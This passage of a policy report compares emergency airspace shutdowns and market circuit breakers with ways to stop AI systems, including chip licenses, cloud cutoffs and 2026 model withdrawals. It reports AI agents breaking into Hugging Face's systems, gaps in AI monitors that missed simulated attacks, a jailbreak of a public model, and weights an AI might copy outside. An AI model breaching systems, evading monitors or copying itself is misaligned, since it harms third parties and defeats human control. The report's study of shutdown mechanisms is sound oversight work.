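An official also has to know that he has the authority. A few weeks before the 2004 hearing, Sliney was working at the approach control for New York when an unidentified aircraft came toward the city at 16,000 feet and about 300 knots. NORAD asked whether he was requesting a military response. He didn't know whether he was allowed to, and it took several minutes of discussion with NORAD and FAA headquarters to find out that he was. An aircraft at that speed covers five nautical miles a minute, and this one was already southeast of Manhattan when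 he got his answer. It was a civilian photography flight that no one had coordinated with the controllers.

The ground stop was also a familiar tool. In July 2026, for instance, the FAA briefly held all American Airlines flights on the ground during a computer failure at the airline, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA briefly grounds all American Airlines flights over IT outage* (2026). Managers who handle such orders regularly don't need to ask what a ground stop means. If the order had been unfamiliar, they would have called back to ask whether it covered cargo flights or aircraft already taxiing. The landing order was unfamiliar, but it consisted of steps that controllers and pilots carried out every day, such as changing a destination and starting a descent.

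Airlines are few, they need a license to operate, and their crews follow controllers' instructions many times on every flight. An airline that ignored a stop would risk its whole business for a few more flights. The FAA can also address airlines by the kind of license they hold, without listing them. In one sentence, the FAA's *November 14 Addendum* (2025) to an emergency order required every scheduled airline to cut its domestic flights at certain airports by at least 3 percent, starting at 6 a.m. the next day. If thousands of unlicensed owners had operated the airliners, the FAA would have had to find them first and would have had less to threaten them with.

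Aircraft carry limited fuel, so stopping departures eventually clears the sky even without an order to land. In November 2026, departures were stopped but no one ordered aircraft already flying to land early. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time of the order and fewer than 400 when he gave an update that evening, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Traffic Control Outage Explained*. If he was speaking at his 8:30 p.m. briefing, almost 90 percent had landed in a little over four and a half hours. Some of the remaining flights may have left after the stop ended at 8:15. A landing order is much faster. On September 11, almost 75 percent of aircraft were down within an hour.

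Finally, a parked aircraft is safe. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling it. If grounded airliners needed similar care, officials would have had to arrange it before stopping flights, and a mistaken stop could have killed people.

### Pilots who disobey or never hear the order

The table shows which of these features were present in three difficult cases.

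| Feature | Interval it shortens | Hijacked flights | Private visual flights | 737 MAX in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance for every flight | Completion | Hijackers ignored it | Often not needed | Present |
| Aircraft visible and in radio contact | Mainly completion | Mostly lost | Sometimes | Present |
| One center reaches all controllers | Completion | Present, but no help | Only for pilots talking to a controller | Present |
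| Authority usable at a low level | Decision | Present | Present, but its reach was unclear in 2026 | Absent |
| Tool in routine use | Decision and completion | Present for the ground stop | Less familiar | Absent |
| Few, licensed, obedient operators | Completion | Absent | Licensed, but numerous | Present |
| Limited fuel | Completion | Present, but too slow | Present | Present |
| Parked aircraft are safe | Both | Present, once landed | Present | Present |

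Most of these features only work if the pilot cooperates. A hijacker can keep flying without a controller's clearance. When Sliney gave the landing order, only one of the four hijacked aircraft was still in the air, so crews who could be expected to obey were in control of all but one of about 4,500 flights. Compliance above 99.9 percent would be excellent in a radio failure, where each additional aircraft on the ground reduces the danger a little, but in an attack the one aircraft that disobeys may cause nearly all the harm. Only limited fuel would have forced the hijackers down, and they meant to crash long before it ran out.

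At the 2004 hearing, commissioners asked about devices that would work without the pilot's cooperation. One was a transponder that no one in the cockpit could switch off. Sliney supported it, and Belger said the FAA had begun work on a rule to require it. Another would dump an airliner's fuel by remote control to make it less destructive in a crash. Belger said only that this might have some merit. Either device would have made a stop harder to resist, but remote fuel dumping would have created a new way to endanger an aircraft whose crew was doing nothing wrong.

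Most private pilots flying visually are willing to obey the order, but they may never hear of it because they have no controller to talk to. Controllers may also know little about such an aircraft even when they can see it on radar. They identified the photography flight near New York only after Customs staff, who had better radar, traced its path back to its departure airport.

A fast shutdown depends on nearly everyone stopping without individual enforcement. The government can ban flights by law, as it did on September 11, and most pilots have a strong reason to comply once they hear of the ban because they could lose their licenses. Those who don't comply have to be stopped one by one, and on September 12 it took two F-16s to force one Cessna to land. That is feasible for a dozen aircraft, but it would not have been for the 4,500 that controllers landed the day before.

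### Why the 737 MAX still took days

The US grounding of the MAX took no longer than one flight to carry out, so almost all of the 85 hours went into making the decision.

Both features missing from the MAX case affect the decision to stop. The head of the FAA held the power to ground a model in an emergency, and he did not use it routinely. Boston Center could stop its own departures on September 11, but the Seattle engineers who wanted the MAX grounded had to persuade their managers.

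Giving the engineers Sliney's freedom would have had a drawback, because a grounding is harder to withdraw than a ground stop. The Command Center can lift a mistaken ground stop within an hour, whereas the MAX grounding lasted 20 months, so requiring more agreement for a grounding makes sense. A grounding that expired after two days unless the head of the agency renewed it would have been closer to a ground stop, and the agency might reasonably have let an engineer order one.

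Officials can decide quickly when those at a low level have the authority to stop flights and use it routinely, but these conditions don't guarantee a quick decision. The Command Center met both conditions in January 2023, yet the FAA took 16 hours to stop departures, probably because the danger was much less obvious than on September 11.

Officials can't use any of the eight features to decide when to stop. Beyond a certain point, carrying out an order faster can't make up for deciding slowly. If the FAA had been able to land every MAX within one minute of its 2019 order, flights would have ended a few hours sooner at most, compared with 24 hours sooner if it had made the decision a day earlier.

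The two intervals affect each other, since officials will order a stop more readily if they know that it will work and that they can undo it. The safe state removes most of the danger of carrying out the order, and with it one of the main reasons to hesitate.

### Stock trading stops faster

Clearing the sky took two and a half hours. That was very fast for shutting down a whole industry, but US stock exchanges have stopped trading in seconds.

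Stock exchanges use market-wide circuit breakers, which are rules that halt all stock trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by a set amount from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, a computer system checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. The exchanges then send out a halt message for each stock.

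The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Time since the market opened | Fall in the index by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes | 7.6 percent |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 6 minutes | 9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | 12 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Nearly 3.5 hours | 5.2 percent |

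Each halt covered more than 9,000 stocks and similar securities. Trading also stopped in about 900,000 kinds of options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Some trades still went through, and the options exchanges later canceled about 5,000 of them.

Trading is much easier to stop than flying. An exchange can queue or reject orders, while planes already in the air have to be landed safely. Halting a market carries some risk because investors can't sell while bad news continues to arrive, but a 15-minute halt is unlikely to ruin many of them. Aviation may still be the fastest to shut down among industries that move people and heavy machinery.

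The decision time of about one second also depends on when the count starts. Oil prices collapsed on the evening before the first halt, and stock index futures (contracts on the future level of the index) fell by their 5 percent overnight limit. Someone watching those markets had reason to expect trouble many hours before the halt at 9:34 the next morning. The circuit breaker looks instantaneous because the people who wrote the rule also chose the event from which the time is measured.

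The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the futures trade, did not receive the automatic messages. On each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call before the index reached the threshold, and CME staff stopped trading by hand when they heard that it had. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts changed hands. That is slow for electronic trading, but far quicker than the 22 minutes between the second impact on September 11 and the national ground stop. CME staff were fast because they had nothing to decide. Agreeing on the trigger in advance therefore saved most of the time, and the automatic messages saved only about a minute more.

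The circuit breakers also show that a tool can work even if it is rarely used. They had halted the market only once before 2020, in 1997, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). But the exchanges' data systems run tests four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20 percent fall, and they agreed on a common procedure the following March. The FAA had not rehearsed clearing or reopening the sky in a comparable way before September 11, at least not recently.

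### What a fixed trigger gains and loses

With a fixed trigger, no one needs the courage to stop a valuable industry, and no chief executive can prevent the halt by phoning the president. Because the rule is public, everyone can also plan for the halt. The FAA's decision on the MAX had neither advantage.

The market halts worked mechanically, but it is less clear whether they did any good. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices became steadier after trading resumed. This is weak evidence, since a panic can also subside by itself, and the exchanges were judging their own system. On the first three days, prices rose briefly after the halt and then fell further.

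*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, measuring changes around the halts against those in a comparison group. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' quoted prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. On balance, the study found that the halts helped stabilize the market.

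A known trigger could also cause the panic it is meant to prevent, if investors rush to sell before trading halts. Economists call this the magnet effect. Research by the exchanges' industry federation, reported in the trade publication Global Trading, found instead that traders held back just before a halt. The federation has an interest in that result, but it is some evidence that the halts did not feed the panic.

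Choosing the threshold took decades of trial and error. Bauguess wrote after the second halt that the triggers had been too tight in October 1997 and too loose in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged without setting them off. Regulators then narrowed the thresholds and replaced the Dow Jones average with the broader S&P 500, according to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, a 2020 blog post by the stock exchange IEX.

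Even a good threshold leaves gaps. After 3:25 p.m., only a 20 percent fall in the index halts trading, so when the index began falling again at about that time on March 16, 2020, a drop past 13 percent would no longer have triggered a halt. The rule also depends on one company's calculation of the index, and the working group recommended an independent second calculation in case the first fails.

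A fixed trigger would have been hard to write for September 11. A rule that stopped all departures after two simultaneous hijackings would have taken effect at about 9:01, when the Command Center heard about the second one. That was 24 minutes before Sliney's order but too late to keep United 93 on the ground. Whoever wrote the rule would also have had to imagine hijackers who could fly, and almost no one at the FAA had. False reports of hijackings could also have triggered it, and there were several that morning. A false alarm would be tolerable if it stopped departures for an hour, but much less so if it kept the country's aircraft on the ground for two days.

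Aircraft crashes are easier to count, so a trigger for type groundings is more plausible. A rule that grounded any model after two crashes within six months would have stopped the MAX on March 10, 2019, 85 hours before the FAA did. But it would also ground popular models for no good reason. If a sound airliner has one fatal crash in every 5 million flights, a model that makes 10 million flights a year has about a 50 percent chance of crashing again within 132 days of its last crash, the interval between the two MAX accidents. The MAX fleet was making only about 1,250 flights a day, so at the same crash rate its chance of a second crash in that time was about 3 percent. A sensible trigger would therefore use crashes per flight, with a threshold that regulators set before they know which manufacturer it will affect. An official would still need to watch for cases like the MD-11, where a single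 crash justified a grounding.

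## Where AI systems could be stopped

The company that runs a hosted model can refuse any request, much as an air traffic controller can withhold a clearance. An emergency stop could also target the data centers that do the computing, the chips inside them, or their electricity supply.

### Access to hosted models

A developer can reject all requests to a model, or only those from one customer. Users are less able to resist this than pilots are to resist a ground stop. A hijacker can fly without a clearance, but a user can't get answers from a remote server that rejects their requests. Cutting access also stops AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, because they need a new answer from the model for each step.

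Several companies may have to act to withdraw a model completely. The largest cloud companies sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. OpenAI has no operational control over the computers Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon now offers OpenAI's models too, so withdrawing one would require at least OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon to stop serving it. No office directs all three companies the way the Command Center directs air traffic facilities.

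Blocking requests probably takes minutes, since AI companies routinely suspend individual accounts. Deciding to block them could take much longer. OpenAI set a time limit for such decisions after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. In March 2019, by contrast, the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying until it had evidence of a fault common to the plane's two crashes.

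The time limit is useful only if the monitor detects the danger. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it is judging its own system in hindsight. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

Customers can also stop the agents they use. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach other systems, for a single request or for a company's entire account. But in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

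Closing public access to a model does not stop the developer's staff from using it internally or halt the developer's training runs, and customers can move to a competitor's model within hours if their software allows it.

### Data centers and cloud companies

The owners of the computers can also stop internal use and training. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

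OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The five big owners, together with SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, could probably cut off most of this computing power. Seven companies would have to act, fewer than the 22 regional centers that carried out the landing order.

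A cloud company can shut down a customer's machines remotely with ordinary software commands, so it could complete a shutdown quickly. Choosing which machines to stop is harder. The five developers accounted for about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 40 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation. Much of the rest did unrelated work, such as choosing advertisements or running models for biology and robotics. A cloud company knows who is renting a machine but may not know what the customer is running on it.

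A data center's customers can also change. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic. An official with an outdated list of customers could shut the site to stop xAI's models and cut off Anthropic's instead.

The geographic concentration of AI computing power makes a stop somewhat easier. Since 2022, 72 percent of that power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The 737 MAX fleet was much more scattered, with US airlines flying less than a fifth of it.

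Three accidents in late 2025 showed how far a failure at one company can spread. A fault in the system that looks up network addresses took down a database service in northern Virginia run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their users and filters out attacks, twice broke its own network with faulty changes.

| Date in 2025 | Company | AI services affected | Main disruption | Time to full recovery |
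|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | AWS | Perplexity, an AI search service | About 2.5 hours | About 15 hours |
| November 18 | Cloudflare | ChatGPT and Claude, among others | About 3 hours | Just under 6 hours |
| December 5 | Cloudflare | Claude and Perplexity, among others | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

In November, two rival developers' products became unreachable at the same time because both relied on Cloudflare. The failure cut users off from the models, but the computers running the models were presumably still working. Such accidents also make companies like Cloudflare look more powerful than they would be in a deliberate stop, because nobody had time to work around the failures. A developer that wanted to keep operating could move its traffic to another network within days, or carry it on its own network, as Google does.

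### New chips and installed chips

Control over chip production is far more concentrated than control over data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that halting production worldwide is technically feasible, but they leave aside the legal and political obstacles.

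Halting production would not remove the chips already in data centers. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running, if installation takes three months. The table shows a scenario in which all sales stopped on the last day of that year. It assumes that owners install every delivered chip, that none wear out, and that without the stop the total would have grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, a recent rate.

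| Time after the stop | Running if sales stop | Running if sales continue |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 16 million | 16 million |
| 3 months | 20 million | About 20 million |
| 6 months | 20 million | About 26 million |
| 12 months | 20 million | About 42 million |

A sales stop removes no computing power on the first day, and the total grows by a quarter as owners install chips they have already received. If installation takes six months, only 12 million chips are running at first and the total grows by two-thirds. After a year, however, the world has less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had. A sales stop is therefore a way to slow AI development over years. The equivalent in aviation would have been to ban Boeing from delivering new MAX jets while the 387 in service kept flying.

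### Chips that need a license

Chips could be designed so that they can be disabled after installation. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a protected security module to every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, and the module would block any chip that lacked a required license.

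*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licensing scheme that uses firmware, the software that operates a chip. The regulator signs each license with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature. Each license allows a set amount of computation. The chip counts the computation it performs and halts at the limit unless it has another license stored. It accepts only licenses numbered higher than any it has used before, so the owner cannot reuse one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder form, in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

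The license runs out like an aircraft's fuel, so the regulator can stop the chips by refusing to issue new licenses, without sending the chips a signal. How fast they stop depends on how much work each license allows. Suppose a license covers 30 days of continuous work and renewals are spread evenly over the month. If the regulator then refuses all renewals, half of the chips in continuous use stop within 15 days and the last after 30. Chips that work at half speed last twice as long, and owners with spare licenses can continue longer still.

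A license that covered only one hour would allow a stop almost as fast as a ground stop. But a fault at the license office that lasted longer than an hour would shut down every chip that depended on its licenses, much as accidentally deleted files stopped US departures in January 2023.

Many of the necessary chip security features already exist. CNAS noted that iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorized apps, and that Google remotely checks whether chips in its data centers have been compromised. But commercial versions generally don't protect against a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to strengthen them enough to do so, or until mid-2025 at the earliest if they had started immediately. As an intermediate step, it suggested chips that reveal tampering to a visiting inspector even if they can't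 prevent it.

Work on the idea since then has mainly produced proposals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each chip of an upcoming generation, which would be much harder to defeat than a single block. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four. No such system is known to control the world's AI chips today, and companies could not easily add the strongest versions to chips already in use.

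The licensing system could spread quickly through new chips, because the world's computing power is growing so fast. If it keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, chips less than a year old will make up 62 percent of the total, and those less than two years old will make up 85 percent. But if the requirement had begun at the end of 2025, older chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s would have been left without a license, more than eleven times what OpenAI was using.

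Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used by AI companies outside Google and Amazon, opposes building kill switches into chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the prospect of government access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

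Part of this objection does not apply to the CNAS design. Nvidia objects to secret backdoors and switches that work without the user's knowledge, but a licensing system would be public and the buyer would know the terms. The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure is stronger. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who disabled the license office could eventually stop every chip. Requiring several parties to sign each license would protect against a stolen key, but it would also let any one of them stop the chips by refusing.

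### Location checks

The United States has made more progress with a less ambitious measure, checking where chips are, mainly to catch smuggling to China. In the most automatic version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a cryptographic key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers and the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, someone who extracted the key from the chip could answer from somewhere else.

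Nvidia had built location-verification software by December 2025, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software was optional, and the company planned to offer it first on its newest chips, which had better security features. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking rules in a proposed law, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

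On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its location tool. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is probably about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, or less. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

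The proposed law is the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and periodic inspections would count as one. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice.

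A location check shows officials where a chip is but does not stop it, so it is more like radar than a clearance. The committee's text also covers only chips that go to or change hands in foreign countries, so it would leave out most of the world's AI computing power, which is in the United States. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a Georgetown University research center, concludes that the checks are affordable and would produce leads for investigators, but have significant shortcomings. It recommends combining them with physical inspections.

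### Electricity

A data center operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort if no one can verify what the chips are doing. A shutdown works on any chip and any model, and needs no new technology.

A data center's operator is in a better position to shut down the AI systems there than the electricity company is. Large data centers have batteries and generators for power failures, and some generate their own electricity all the time. If the electricity company disconnects such a site without the operator's help, the chips keep running until the fuel runs out. A power cut could also shut down unrelated services, because a building that trains a frontier model may hold a hospital's records or a bank's payment system.

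Whoever gives the order also has to know which buildings hold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, apparently in H100-equivalents. Researchers using public sources had traced only 15 percent of them to particular facilities. They could trace 15.7 million to an owner, which helps if the owner cooperates. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller sites may look like ordinary buildings.

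OpenAI's data centers used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing that load among 10-megawatt sites would take 190 of them. A large training run would be difficult to split across so many sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Finished models would be much easier to spread out, since each copy can run alone.

### Open-weight models and copied weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it. Hugging Face or another platform can delete the file and prevent new downloads, but people who already have it can keep running it and pass it on. Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist.

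Stolen weights pose the same problem, as would weights that an AI system had copied to outside computers. A developer can change its passwords and shut down its own data centers without affecting the copy. The copy still needs hardware. If it takes eight powerful chips to run, a site with 10,000 chips, small enough for satellites to miss, could run 1,250 copies at once.

Cloud companies could stop much of the use of open-weight models, because many customers rent access to them instead of running them on their own machines. Licensed chips and power cuts would also work, since neither depends on which model is running. But small models fit on laptops and phones, and most chip proposals don't cover those devices. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro.

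How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In May 2026 it still described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". They may trail by longer in some abilities, and the gap may have changed since.

If open-weight models still trail the best hosted models by about three months, stopping a dangerous hosted model would keep its abilities out of use for only a limited time. Safety officials took 20 months to return the MAX to service. In that time, open-weight developers could match the stopped model and go well past it, though they might progress more slowly if they could no longer learn from the outputs of the best hosted models.

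### Whether AI has a safe state

Developers regularly save a training run's weights and the other data they need to resume it, so a sudden stop destroys only the work since the last save. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each and saves once an hour. A power cut would lose half an hour of work on average, worth $150,000, while leaving the chips idle for a day would cost $7.2 million. As with an airliner, most of the cost comes from staying stopped, so officials could order a short pause with little fear of doing lasting damage. Unlike a parked aircraft, a saved run can be copied and continued elsewhere.

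Stopping an agent in the middle of a task is riskier. If it has paid only half of a company's employees, someone has to find out which ones before restarting the payments. Letting it finish the current payment would help, much as the FAA let airborne MAX jets continue to their next landing. But if the agent is attacking another company's network, every extra step may do harm. Any program it has already installed on other computers may also keep running after its access ends.

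The people who depend on a model may also suffer when it stops. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but it would have more trouble if it had cut staff because a model sorts urgent scans from routine ones. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt such workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said small companies face more risk than large ones because they are more likely to depend on a single frontier model.

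Exceptions would reduce the harm, as they did for air ambulances on September 11, but they require knowing who the users are. A hospital may buy its scan-sorting software from a small firm that rents a model through a cloud company, so the model's developer may not know that the hospital depends on it. Guccione recommends that organizations list the models they rely on and prepare a fallback for their most important work. A shared register of critical users would let a developer keep those users connected during a shutdown, as the Command Center recorded the purpose of each exempt flight.

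The choice of switch also affects who could be hurt. Nvidia says its chips are in CT scanners, MRI machines and the systems that track aircraft on radar. A switch on every Nvidia chip could therefore endanger patients and interfere with aircraft landings. CNAS wanted its licenses mainly for data center chips, which avoids most of that danger. Closing access to one hosted model avoids nearly all of it, except for equipment that relies on that model.

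### The chokepoints compared with aviation

Access to hosted models most resembles the ordinary air traffic system, because every use requires permission and companies already deny access to some individual users. The chip licenses in the table are hypothetical.

| Aviation feature | Hosted models | Data centers and clouds | New chips | Chip licenses | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission each time | Yes, for every request | No, machines run until someone stops them | Only where exports need approval | Yes, at each renewal | No, power flows until someone cuts it |
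| Activity is visible | Requests are, but their purpose may not be | Customers are, but their calculations may not be | Largely, with few factories | Only as far as chips report their use | Large sites are, small ones may not be |
| One center reaches everyone | Only within each company | Only within each company | No, but TSMC comes close | Yes, if one office issues licenses | No |
| Low-level authority | Yes, for OpenAI's response staff | Varies by company | Unlikely | Depends on the rules | Yes, for a site operator in an emergency |
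| Routine use | Yes, for single accounts | Yes, for single customers | Yes, for export limits | No | Yes, for maintenance and grid emergencies |
| Few, obedient operators | Few developers, many users | Five companies own 71 percent | Very few | Few issuers, many chip owners | Many sites and suppliers |
| Limited fuel | No | No | No, installed chips last for years | Yes, the license runs out | Only when a site is on backup fuel |
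| Safe once stopped | Depends on the users | Training mostly, other work varies | Yes, existing services continue | Depends on what the chip runs | Training mostly, other services may fail |

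## AI shutdowns carried out in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off access to its two newest hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work after deciding it had become too risky.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave the model only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking.

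Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government heard of it almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

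The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Digital Today describes three calls with about six senior officials, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused after Bessent told him, "You're making the wrong decision."

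At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He now required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and he warned of civil and criminal penalties. Americans were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

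The completion time was therefore a little over four and a half hours, and Anthropic probably spent only a small part of it switching anything off. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that after reading the letter, Amodei realized he would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. A ground stop order needs no such call, but Lutnick had written a license requirement, and Anthropic had to work out that it amounted to a shutdown.

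Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that all of Anthropic's other models stayed online, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8. The order did not apply to other developers' models either.

### Export control as an off switch

Lutnick relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. His order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department can issue these letters without the usual public notice and comment period, and had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order could reach foreigners living in the United States because, under the "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil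 counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

This rule probably does not cover a hosted model, because the user receives answers and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can obtain part of the technology by training its own model on Fable's answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because compiled software is exempt from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Lutnick also applied the regulation he cited to every foreigner, although it concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, such as Russia and China.

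Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, because the definition of "technology" may cover some of what a model produces, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

These legal doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed first and objected afterward. Airlines do the same with an emergency grounding, but nobody doubts the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on June 23, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, probably before a court could rule. Next time, a developer that expected to win might go to court before complying, which could add days to the shutdown.

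### The disputed danger

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood from its conversations with officials that the jailbreak had prompted the order. The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026).

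Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

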